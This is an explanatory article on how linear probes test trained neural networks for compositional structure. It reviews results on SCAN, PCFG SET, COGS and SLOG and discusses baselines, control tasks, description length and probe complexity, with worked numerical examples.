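# Probing trained networks for compositional structure: what linear probes can and cannot show

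## What is compositional structure, and how are models tested on unseen combinations?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of an input, such as whether a noun is the subject of its sentence, from the numbers that a neural network computes internally for that input. Training the probe does not change the network. Researchers use probes to study, among other things, compositional structure, which means whether a network represents a sentence as a combination of reusable parts, as a grammar does, or as an undivided whole. The underlying dispute began before probes existed and continues today. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain why anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John".

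Much of the evidence comes from training sequence-to-sequence models, networks that turn one sequence into another, on small artificial languages. Whoever wrote the grammar of an artificial language knows what its parts are, whereas people can disagree about the parts of a natural language.

The usual definition of compositionality rules out very little until someone specifies what the parts are and what rules combine them. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, use the linguist Barbara Partee's version, in which the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and on how the syntax combines them. They add that a dictionary listing every sentence as a single part with its own meaning also satisfies this principle.

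### One command and the network that translates it

Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018) introduced SCAN, a language of 20,910 navigation commands, each paired with a sequence of actions. For the command "jump opposite left and walk thrice", the correct output is LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

The parts are easy to see. "Jump" and "walk" name actions. "Opposite left" puts two left turns before the action it modifies, "thrice" repeats whatever it applies to, and "and" puts the translation of its left side before that of its right side:

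$$\text{translate}(x \text{ and } y) = \text{translate}(x)\ \text{translate}(y)$$

Replacing "and" with "after" reverses the order of the two parts, giving WALK WALK WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP. Someone who knows these rules and learns one new verb can carry out every command that contains it. The network is trained only on pairs of commands and action sequences, without being given the rules.

A sequence-to-sequence model has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes in the six words, each starting as a vector (a list of numbers). In the recurrent networks that Lake and Baroni trained, the encoder processes one word at a time and updates a running vector, which after the last word has to represent the entire command. The decoder starts from that vector and produces LTURN, LTURN, JUMP and so on, one action per step, until it produces an end marker. A layer is one stage of this processing. Lake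 and Baroni's best all-round model had two layers of 200 units each, with the second processing the vectors that the first produced. In a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, the encoder processes all six words at once. Each layer produces one vector per word, using a mechanism called attention to mix in information from the other words, and the decoder can draw on all of the final vectors. A network's encoding of an input at a given layer is the vector or vectors it computes for that input there.

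Now suppose a network translates our command correctly although the training data never contained it. It is tempting to say that the network "is compositional", but this runs together three claims:

- The output is right on unseen combinations, that is, on inputs whose parts all occurred in training but never together in this way. This is compositional generalisation.
- The encoding has parts. There is something in it for "jump" and something for "opposite left", and a fixed rule combines them.
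- The network computes the output from those parts. If someone swapped the "jump" part of the encoding for a "walk" part, JUMP would turn into WALK in the output and nothing else would change.

Any of these can hold without the others, except that a network cannot compute its output from parts that its encoding lacks. An encoding may contain a separate "jump" component that the decoder does not use. A network may also produce the right output from chunks larger than the grammar's parts. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of a model that treats two string operations, "repeat" and "copy", as a single operation because training contained many examples of the pair.

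### Three artificial languages

Tests of compositional generalisation leave certain combinations out of the training data but include every part of those combinations. For each kind of split, the table gives an example training input and a held-out test input.

| Split | Training input | Test input |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random | jump opposite right after turn opposite right | jump opposite right after walk around right thrice |
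| SCAN, length | jump around left twice (16 actions) | jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice (25 actions) |
| SCAN, added primitive | jump; run twice | jump twice |
| PCFG SET, held-out pair | repeat reverse remove_second A B , C D | repeat remove_second A B , C D |
| PCFG SET, longer sequences | reverse swap echo A B C | reverse swap echo reverse swap echo reverse swap echo A B C |
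| COGS, lexical | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. |
| COGS, structural (modifier) | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. |
| COGS, structural (depth) | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table. | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor. |

Lake and Baroni tested 180 variants of recurrent network on SCAN, with five runs each. When trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best variant got 99.8% of the rest right. Their best all-round model still got about 93% right when trained on only 4% of the commands. But a random split tests little that is new, because almost every piece of a test command has appeared in training several times.

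In the length split, models train on every command that needs at most 22 actions and are tested on those that need 24 to 48. The best variant reached only 20.8% accuracy, partly because the decoder stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced it to continue to the correct length, accuracy rose to 60.2%, so early stopping does not explain the many errors that remained.

SCAN's best-known result comes from the added-primitive split. The training set contains "jump" only as a bare command, along with every composed command for the other verbs, and the test set consists of composed commands with "jump". The best variant scored 1.2%. The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3%. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that LTURN appears in the outputs of many other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP appears only in the output for "jump". Training therefore gives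 the network many examples of LTURN in longer outputs and none of JUMP.

The network's errors were odd even on "turn left", where it mostly succeeded. In a typical run, all 45 errors were conjunctions in which one half was plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong. It is hard to imagine a person understanding the first command but not the second. Performance on "jump" also improved only gradually with more evidence. With 8 composed "jump" commands added to training, accuracy on the others was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%, whereas someone who had grasped the rule would not need the extra examples.

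PCFG SET, from Hupkes and colleagues, replaces navigation with string editing. For example, "repeat remove_second A B , C D" means drop the second string and repeat what is left, which gives A B A B. Functions nest to any depth, and the lengths and depths of the inputs follow those of a large corpus of English. Hupkes and colleagues trained a recurrent, a convolutional and a Transformer model. The Transformer scored 92% on an ordinary test set, 72% on inputs containing any of four pairs of functions that were never adjacent in training, and 50% on inputs with nine or more functions after training on at most eight. The recurrent model scored 79%, 53% and 30% on the same three tests. The first drop is more interesting because the ordinary test set already consists of new sequences, so a high score there seems to require recombination, though evidently less than the designers expected.

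The sentences in *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) are closer to ordinary English. Models translate them into logical formulas, so "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁). The subscripts are word positions counted from zero, and the formula means that the cat is the one smiling. Besides the ordinary test set, COGS has a generalisation set of 21,000 sentences, 1,000 for each of 21 types of unseen combination.

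Eighteen of the types test lexical generalisation, in which a known word appears in a known structure where it never appeared in training. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training and as an object in the test, or a verb appears only in the active in training and in the passive in the test. The other three types test structural generalisation, in which the sentence structure itself is new. In one, phrases like "on the table" modify only objects in training but modify subjects in the test. The other two nest clauses inside clauses or prepositional phrases inside prepositional phrases, to depth 2 in training and to depths 3 to 12 in the test.

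On the ordinary test set, Kim and Linzen's models scored 96–99%. On the generalisation set, the Transformer averaged 35%, a one-directional recurrent network 32% and a two-directional one 16%, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points between runs that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on the lexical types varied widely, reaching nearly 100% for the Transformer on turning active verbs passive, while accuracy on all three structural types was at or near zero. Raising the number of training examples for each critical word from one to 100 helped considerably, but it could only help with the lexical types. A Transformer five times larger did no better than the original.

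Because 18 of the 21 cases in COGS are lexical and 3 are structural, a model that gets every lexical case right and every structural case wrong has an overall score of 18/21, or about 86%.

### Where models of 2025 and 2026 stand

Specialised systems solved much of this some time ago. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) reviews many methods that come close to perfect on SCAN and COGS, and observes that they need either purpose-built extra training data or drastic changes to the architecture that nobody has shown to scale beyond these benchmarks. MIRAGE, a system from *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), reaches 99.6% on SCAN after training on randomly generated grammars. But it also receives a library of SCAN's rule schemas at test time, which is much more help than Lake and Baroni's networks had. In the same experiments, ordinary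 Transformers trained directly on SCAN still failed on longer sequences and new templates.

General-purpose language models do little better on SCAN than small recurrent networks, and sometimes worse, despite extensive pretraining and thousands of times more parameters. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, both decoder-only models, which process input and output as one sequence without a separate encoder. Across training methods, these models scored 12–23% on SCAN's length split and 69–79% on the "turn left" split. The best small recurrent networks of 2018 scored 20.8% and 90.3%, though the comparison somewhat favors them because those are the top scores among 180 variants. Reinforcement learning raised the length scores by several points, apparently by ranking correct answers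 higher. When Fu and Liu had the Llama model produce ten answers per command and counted a success if any was correct, the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning nearly vanished.

On COGS the same models scored 81–84%, just under the 86% that success on only the lexical cases would give. The closeness of these figures may not mean much, because Fu and Liu list 3,000 test items for COGS, which is the size of the ordinary test set, not the generalisation set. Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. How the largest systems of 2026 would do on these splits remains open.

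There is better evidence on structural generalisation. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites earlier models that scored about 90% on COGS's lexical types and about 0% on its structural ones. With a simplified output format, the structural score rises to 10%. SLOG, a successor to COGS, has 17 categories of structural generalisation. Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, compares systems on it. T5, a pretrained sequence-to-sequence Transformer, and the decoder-only LLaMA both score about 40%, in figures from 2023. A parser that combines a neural network with hand-written rules of composition scores 71%. Wei's system scores 67% and learns its rules from data, although its training targets come from parses that use a hand-designed inventory of 24 grammatical types. Deep nesting remains the clearest weakness of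 T5 and LLaMA. On prepositional phrases nested 5 to 12 deep, T5 scores 17% and LLaMA 21%, while the parser and Wei's system both score 100%.

Some of these failures may be due as much to the test as to the model. *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts) compares an easy COGS task with one on which "no present-day models get any traction", and argues that the gap reflects deep properties of the tasks. For example, if every phrase like "on the table" in the training data modifies an object, then a grammar in which only objects take such phrases fits the data perfectly. English speakers know that this grammar is wrong because they have encountered sentences that COGS leaves out. A score of zero on this type therefore shows that the model did not pick the generalisation the designers intended, but it doesn't show that the model has no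 rules.

### What counts as unseen after pretraining

Lake and Baroni's networks, and Kim and Linzen's, started from random weights, so the experimenters knew every training example. Pretraining removes that certainty. The COGS training set never uses "hedgehog" as an object, but the billions of words of web text used to pretrain a model include the word in every grammatical position.

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, measured how much this matters. They replaced the critical words in COGS with either character strings that do not occur in the pretraining data or entirely new word vectors, and T5 did worse in both cases. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports an extension of the experiment that used models trained from scratch as a control. Performance dropped sharply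 after the replacement for pretrained models but not for those trained from scratch. The drop therefore came from losing the benefit of earlier exposure to the original words, not from the new words being harder.

However, Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining only on non-English text, or even only on program code, also improves generalisation on SCAN and COGS, both of which use English words. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made it worse. So pretraining on language-like data helps in some way besides teaching vocabulary, and a pretrained model's score on COGS combines that benefit with the effect of having seen the test words.

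Even for a model trained from scratch, a new combination may do the same thing as one seen in training. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small decoder-only models on chains of functions and tested them on new chains, many of which computed the same function as a training chain. Models trained only on final outputs did well on those, but scored near zero once Pruthi and colleagues removed the overlap. They conclude that an unseen combination should compute a new function, not just be a new sequence of symbols. The same problem can arise in PCFG SET, where "copy" returns its argument unchanged, so "repeat copy A B" can be a new sequence but gives the same result as "repeat A B". None of the four pairs that Hupkes and colleagues held out involves "copy", so their 72% is more trustworthy than a result from a random split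 would have been.

### What accuracy leaves open

Very different processes can produce the same score, even on a clean test of truly unseen combinations. Wei's system scored 41.4% on one SLOG category, questions with modified noun phrases. When Wei sorted the category's 1,000 sentences by grammatical pattern, the system scored 100% on six patterns (414 sentences) and 0% on the other four (586 sentences). The 41.4% therefore averaged patterns where the system succeeded on every sentence with patterns where it failed on every sentence, rather than reflecting a half-learned skill.

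High scores can also be misleading. Hupkes and colleagues had their trained models process PCFG SET inputs one function at a time, starting with the innermost and pasting each output back into the input for the next step. A model that builds its answer from the parts up should give the same answer this way as when it processes the whole input at once. The Transformer scored 92% on whole inputs, but its two answers matched only 54% of the time. Some of the mismatch may be an artefact, because the data set limits each function argument to five letters and the pasted strings can be longer. Still, the gap is wide enough to doubt that the model was following the grammar's steps.

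In an early study of the encodings themselves, Lake and Baroni compared the encoder's final vectors by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. In a network that had failed on composed "jump" commands, the nearest neighbours of "run" were other verbs, "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65). The nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, and Lake and Baroni think this is why it never applied "twice" or "opposite left" to "jump".

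That is plausible, but a cosine compares whole vectors. The encoding of "jump" may lack whatever marks a word as an action that "twice" can repeat. Or the mark may be there, spread over a few of the 200 numbers and obscured by everything else peculiar to "jump", and the decoder fails to use it. The network gets "jump twice" wrong in both cases, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires searching the encoding for one property at a time, and a linear probe is the simplest tool for this.

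## How is a linear probe built, trained and checked?

A linear probe learns a separate weight for each of the 200 numbers in an encoding, so it can detect a property that cosine similarity could miss.

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to two 2015 papers that fitted classifiers to word vectors, followed in 2016 by Shi, Padhi and Knight's work on the hidden states of a recurrent translation system. The standard formula for a linear probe appears in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio studied image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network.

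### From a frozen network to a score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Lake and Baroni's encoder represents which verb "twice" applies to in SCAN commands like "jump twice and walk". The researcher trains the sequence-to-sequence model as usual, then freezes its weights before training the probe. If the probe's errors could change the encoder, the encoder would learn to supply the label, and the probe's score would no longer describe the original network.

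The researcher next chooses which vector to probe. The encoder has two layers and computes one vector per word in each, so a four-word command has eight vectors. The vectors after the last word are a natural choice because the decoder starts from them. The researcher then runs a few thousand commands, each containing "twice" once, through the encoder and stores the chosen vector $h$ for each command with the correct verb $y$.

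The probe turns each vector into a probability for each possible label:

$$p(y = k \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)_k = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot h + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h + b_j}}$$

Here $w_k$ is the row of the matrix $W$ that belongs to label $k$. SCAN has five verbs, so $W$ has 5 × 200 entries, $b$ has five, and the probe has 1,005 adjustable numbers. If "jump" gets a score of 2, "walk" gets 1 and the other three verbs get 0, the probability of "jump" is $e^2/(e^2 + e + 3)$, or about 0.56. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, the average negative log probability of the correct label:

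$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(y_i \mid h_i)$$

If "jump" is correct, this example adds −ln 0.56, or about 0.58, to the loss. For a numerical label, the researcher drops the softmax and minimises squared error instead. Alain and Bengio point out that the fitting problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore unlikely to result from failed optimisation, though this can't be assumed for a probe with hidden layers.

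Finally, the researcher scores the probe on commands held out of its training data. A probe with enough inputs can fit almost any labels it trains on, so only the held-out score means much.

Researchers usually repeat this procedure for many layers, positions and labels. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) did this for a three-layer, decoder-only GPT-2-style model that computes chains of sums and products modulo 50. For inputs of seven numbers, they trained 896 probes, one for each combination of 16 positions, 4 depths in the network and 14 labels. They used 64% of the examples to fit each probe, 16% to choose its best version and 20% to measure the reported accuracy. In the shortest chains, probes could recover the intermediate result at all six positions where the model computes without producing words. The last input number was largely unrecoverable at those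 positions, but probes could recover it at its own position and just before the answer.

A grid like this can show where information is located, but its highest score is partly due to luck. If 896 probes guessed at random on a two-way label with 100 test examples, the best would score around 66%. The risk is smaller in Liang and Pan's design, because random guessing among 50 values is right 2% of the time, and with 1,000 test examples the best of 896 guessing probes would score only about 3.5%. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting the trend across layers as well as the highest score, and repeating the experiment with different random seeds and data splits.

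### Choosing a label that expresses structure

At the position of "jump", the encoder has just received the vector for "jump" as its input. A probe that identifies the word at that position is only recovering this input, so even a perfect score is not evidence for or against compositional structure.

A better label is the verb that "twice" applies to, because no single word determines it. "Jump twice and walk" and "walk twice and jump" contain the same four words but have different labels. If an encoder just added up its word vectors, it would give both commands the same encoding, so any probe would give both the same answer and get exactly one right. A probe can score well on such pairs only if the encoding preserves something about how the words are arranged.

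However, an encoder can supply the right label without representing phrase structure. In SCAN, "twice" always applies to the nearest verb on its left, so an encoder that only tracks the most recent verb has the right answer at the position of "twice". Reading the label after the last word makes the test harder, because the encoder has to retain the pairing while it processes the rest of the command. But the test still can't distinguish a grammar from the nearest-verb rule, because both give the same label for every SCAN command.

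The table lists kinds of label that express structure, each with a simpler rule that a researcher should compare the probe against.

| Kind of label | Example | Correct label | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constituent span | jump opposite left and walk thrice | "left" and "walk" are in different phrases | split at "and" or "after" |
| Scope | walk and jump twice | "twice" covers only "jump" | nearest verb on the left |
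| Argument role | The baby liked the hedgehog. | "hedgehog" is what the baby liked | noun after the verb |
| Link between two words | The cake on the table burned. | "cake" is the subject of "burned" | nearest noun on the left (gives "table") |
| Intermediate result | repeat remove_second A B , C D | A B, before "repeat" applies | first string in the input |

The sentence about the cake is the most useful of these because the rule and the grammar give different answers. Labels that link two words also need a different formula. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a bilinear probe, which scores each word $j$ as a candidate for the word that $i$ depends on:

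$$p(j \mid i) = \text{softmax}_j(h_j^\top A h_i + b)$$

Probing for intermediate results can even distinguish between two procedures that give the same final answer. For example, in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained recurrent networks with 15 hidden units to solve bracketed sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). These networks output a single number, so they resemble the encoder half of a sequence-to-sequence model. A network that works out each bracket separately and then combines the results should hold −1 after reading the 3, while one that keeps a running total for the whole expression should hold 6.

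Either procedure can give the correct final answer, so Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema trained one linear probe for each sequence of intermediate values. On expressions containing nine numbers, the predictions for the running total had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values, compared with 0.52 for the bracket-by-bracket values. The two sequences coincide in parts of many expressions, so the 0.52 does not mean that the networks partly follow the bracket-by-bracket procedure. The running-total probe still did poorly on expressions that nest to the right, and its predictions changed gradually where the true total jumps.

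How a label is defined can matter as much as what it describes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes scored only 62–75% when they labelled each piece as black or white, but 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Someone who tried only the colour labels might have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly. Belinkov objects more generally that a probe can find only properties that someone has defined beforehand. Artificial languages reduce this problem because their grammars supply a list of candidate properties, but a network may divide up the task differently from the grammar.

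### Baselines

Belinkov gives the hypothetical example of a probe that scores 87.8. Whether that score is high or low depends on what a simpler method would score.

Suppose the task is to label nouns as subject or object, and the data contain ten uses of "hedgehog", nine as subject, and ten of "cake", eight as object. A majority baseline always gives the most common label. With $n_k$ examples of label $k$ out of $N$, it scores

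$$\text{majority} = \frac{\max_k n_k}{N} = \frac{11}{20} = 55\%$$

A word-identity baseline gives each word its own most common label. With $n_{w,k}$ counting how often word $w$ has label $k$,

$$\text{word identity} = \frac{\sum_w \max_k n_{w,k}}{N} = \frac{9 + 8}{20} = 85\%$$

The probe's 87.8% accuracy looks much less impressive when compared with the word-identity baseline. We can measure the difference by the share of a baseline's errors that the probe removes, $1 - \text{probe error}/\text{baseline error}$. This share is 1 − 12.2/45 = 0.73 for the majority baseline and 1 − 12.2/15 = 0.19 for word identity. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses the same ratio for numerical labels, with a probe trained on shuffled labels as the baseline.

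Training the probe on a fixed random vector for each word also measures how much word identity contributes. SCAN has only 13 input words, and 13 random vectors of 200 numbers are practically certain to be linearly independent, so a linear probe can assign any label to each word. If the probe is 85% accurate on the random vectors and 88% on the encodings, only three points come from anything beyond the word itself.

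An untrained encoder is a more demanding comparison. It has the same architecture as the trained one but keeps its random starting weights. It still mixes the words together in order, so its final vector depends on the whole command. Alain and Bengio found that random layers could even make a label easier to read. In an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% on the way through the layers. If a probe scores 96% on a trained encoder and 90% on an untrained one, then training accounts for

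$$\Delta = \text{accuracy}_{\text{trained}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{untrained}} = 96 - 90 = 6 \text{ points}$$

This comparison helps show what the network learned. The untrained encoder's 90% score means that the property can be decoded from its encodings too, but training did not produce that result.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Baselines change what the probe reads. Control tasks keep the encodings and change the labels, to measure how much the probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set as the real task and kept that label wherever the word occurred. For part-of-speech tagging, "walk" might become a preposition in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to memorise a table of words and labels. The measure they propose is

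$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

They tested it on ELMo, a pretrained recurrent language model rather than a sequence-to-sequence one. An MLP probe has one or more nonlinear hidden layers, and those in the table have one.

| Task | Probe | Task accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
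| Part of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Link between words | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Link between words | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the large MLP scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe but memorised far more. Dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, did not reliably help, but cutting the hidden layer to 10 units did. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

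That explanation points to a weakness in the measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probing method that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. It would rank last in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper argues that randomly assigning labels doesn't guarantee that the encoding lacks the information the control task requires. If word identity is easy to read from the encoding, the control task is easy however limited the probe is.

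This problem is serious on SCAN. With 13 words and 200 numbers per vector, a linear probe can probably learn any random labelling of the words perfectly at their own positions. A probe that found the scope of "twice" 95% of the time would then have a selectivity of −5 percentage points (95 minus 100), even though a table giving each word a fixed label could not produce its answers. Belinkov notes that these control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to extend them to properties of sentences.

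A control should be designed around whatever the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of decoder-only models, trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state into another run would succeed. Copying succeeded more often at earlier positions, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved the relationship between position and label but removed any other relationship between state and label. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average for the two models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For SCAN, a similar control could shuffle labels among commands of the same length with "twice" in the same place.

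Shuffling labels across all examples is a weaker check. Shuffled labels follow no rule that carries over to new examples, so a probe trained on them scores about chance on held-out data even if it memorised every training example. That score is a useful baseline but shows little about how much the probe can memorise.

### Description length

A probe can reach the same final accuracy on two encodings but need 100 examples to learn the property from one and 10,000 from the other. In a 2020 proposal that Belinkov reviews, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov capture this difference by measuring how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the encodings. The total reflects both how well the probe predicts and how much effort it takes to reach that performance.

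One way to calculate it is to send the labels in blocks that end at examples $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$. The first block goes without any help, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label when there are $K$ equally likely labels. Both sides then train the same probe on everything sent so far, and use its probabilities to compress the next block:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_{t_i+1}, \dots, y_{t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1}, \dots, h_{t_{i+1}})$$

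where $\theta_i$ are the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Take 1,000 two-way labels, with blocks ending at 100, 400 and 1,000. Without a probe they cost 1,000 bits. Suppose that with one encoding the probe needs 0.3 bits per label in the second block and 0.1 in the third. The total is 100 + 90 + 60 = 250 bits. With another encoding it needs 0.9 bits per label in the second block and 0.1 in the third, for a total of 100 + 270 + 60 = 430 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the property is easier to extract from the first encoding.

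Description length still depends on the type of probe and the data, and it needs the same baselines as accuracy. If an untrained encoder also gave 250 bits, that would weaken any claim about what training had achieved.

### Linear or more expressive probes

The argument for linear probes is that a more powerful probe might compute the result itself instead of reading it from the network. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema chose a linear model for their arithmetic networks because they wanted it to read out intermediate results, not compute them. A large enough probe trained on SCAN encodings could learn to reconstruct the command and parse it, and its success would then mostly reflect its own training. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give the extreme case of a language model trained to write captions from the output of a frozen image encoder. The language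 model is formally a probe of that encoder, but much of what it does plainly comes from its own learning.

Neural networks are nonlinear, and only the final layer of a classifier has to make its classes linearly separable, so earlier layers may well store properties nonlinearly. For example, Lee and colleagues cite work on recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric shells instead of along a direction.

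Tiago Pimentel and colleagues raised a more fundamental objection in 2020. In their view, probing estimates the mutual information $I(z;h)$, the number of bits that the encoding $h$ provides about the property $z$. A probe's cross-entropy, measured in bits, gives a lower bound:

$$I(z;h) \geq H(z) - \text{cross-entropy}$$

$H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the encoding, which is 1 bit for a balanced two-way label. If a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits, it gives an estimate of 0.6 bits of information about the property. If an MLP has a cross-entropy of 0.1 bits, the encoding provides at least 0.9 bits, so the linear probe's estimate was too low. On this view, researchers should use the most powerful probe they can train.

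The objection is correct about information, but information is the wrong quantity to measure here. An encoder can't add information about a command, and a layer that gives every SCAN command a different vector loses none. At every such layer, $I(z;h)$ is therefore at its maximum for every property that the command determines, even if the encoder is untrained. Alain and Bengio discuss the same problem for images. Later layers of a network can't contain more information about the picture than earlier ones, yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. They conclude that the information becomes more usable, and compare a photograph of a lion, which a person can recognise, with the same file printed as a page of code, which a person can't.

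Pimentel and colleagues' own solution was to compare the encoding with a reduced version of it, $c(h)$, such as one that keeps only the identity of the word:

$$\text{gain} = I(z;h) - I(z;c(h))$$

If the full encoding provides 0.9 bits and word identity alone provides 0.7, the gain is 0.2 bits. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later found this criterion almost equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, in theory and in experiments. In a separate paper the same year, Pimentel and colleagues moved closer to the opposing view and asked researchers to report accuracy for probes ranging from simple to complex.

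It makes sense to start with a linear probe when testing for compositional structure. The claim being tested is that an encoding has separate parts in a form that later processing can use, and the next layer of a network typically begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, much as a linear probe does. If an MLP succeeds where the linear probe fails, the result is still worth reporting, along with the MLP's control score, because the property may be encoded nonlinearly. But the more complex the probe, the weaker the evidence. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to any algorithm.

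### Which examples to keep

Liang and Pan ran about 5,000 test examples for each input length and kept only those that the model answered correctly. This suits their aim of finding out how the model computes when it succeeds, but it means the score describes only the examples the model got right.

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 commands right, and a probe for the scope of "twice" is correct on 95% of those and on 50% of the other 400. The probe's accuracy is 77% over all commands and 95% when the model's failures are filtered out. Both figures are accurate, but the 95% doesn't show that the model generally encodes scope. Filtering also removes the comparison needed to link the encoding to the model's errors. If the probe also scored 95% on the failures, a lack of scope information would not explain them.

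The problem is worst on tests of generalisation. Lake and Baroni's best network on the added-primitive split got 1.2% of the composed "jump" commands right, so a filter for correct answers would discard about 99% of the commands that make the split interesting. The remaining commands may also be unusual, for instance shorter or with a different mix of labels, so the researcher has to recompute every baseline on the filtered set. If half of all commands have the label "jump" but 80% of the correctly answered ones do, the majority baseline rises from 50% to 80%.

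A subtler effect occurs when the label is part of the output. For example, a correct action sequence for "jump twice and walk" shows which verb "twice" applies to. If the model answers this command correctly, the decoder's activations must therefore carry that information by the time it has produced the whole sequence, whatever the encoder did with it. A researcher can avoid most of these difficulties by training the probe on all the examples and reporting its accuracy separately for commands the model got right and wrong.

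## What does a high probe score rule out, and what does a low one?

The verbs "jump", "walk" and "run" combine with the modifiers "left", "twice" and "thrice" to make nine SCAN commands. An encoder could represent these commands with a conjunctive code or an additive one. A conjunctive code gives each command its own vector, unrelated to the others. In its simplest form, it has nine coordinates, one for each command. An additive code gives each word a vector and represents a command as the sum of its verb and modifier vectors. In its simplest form, it needs only six coordinates, one for each word.

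| Command | Conjunctive code | Additive code |
|---|---|---|
| jump left | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 0 0 |
| jump twice | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 1 0 |
| jump thrice | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 1 |
| walk twice | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 1 0 |

A linear probe trained on all nine commands to predict the verb scores 100% on both the additive and the conjunctive code. With the additive code, the label "jump" needs a positive weight on one coordinate. With the conjunctive code, it needs positive weights on three coordinates, one for each command that contains the word, so the probe has only memorised which commands contain "jump".

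If the probe is trained without "jump twice", the second coordinate of the conjunctive code is 0 in all eight remaining commands, so training never changes the weights attached to it. If those weights start at zero, the prediction for "jump twice" depends only on the probe's biases. "Jump" has two training examples and the other verbs have three each, so the bias for "jump" ends up lowest, and the probe predicts "walk" or "run".

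With the additive code, the probe classifies "jump twice" correctly because the weight it learned on the "jump" coordinate from "jump left" and "jump thrice" also works here. The verb coordinates already explain every label, and the solution with the widest margin gives the modifiers no weight. The probe therefore doesn't treat "twice" as evidence against "jump", though in principle it could have learned to, since the two never occur together in training.

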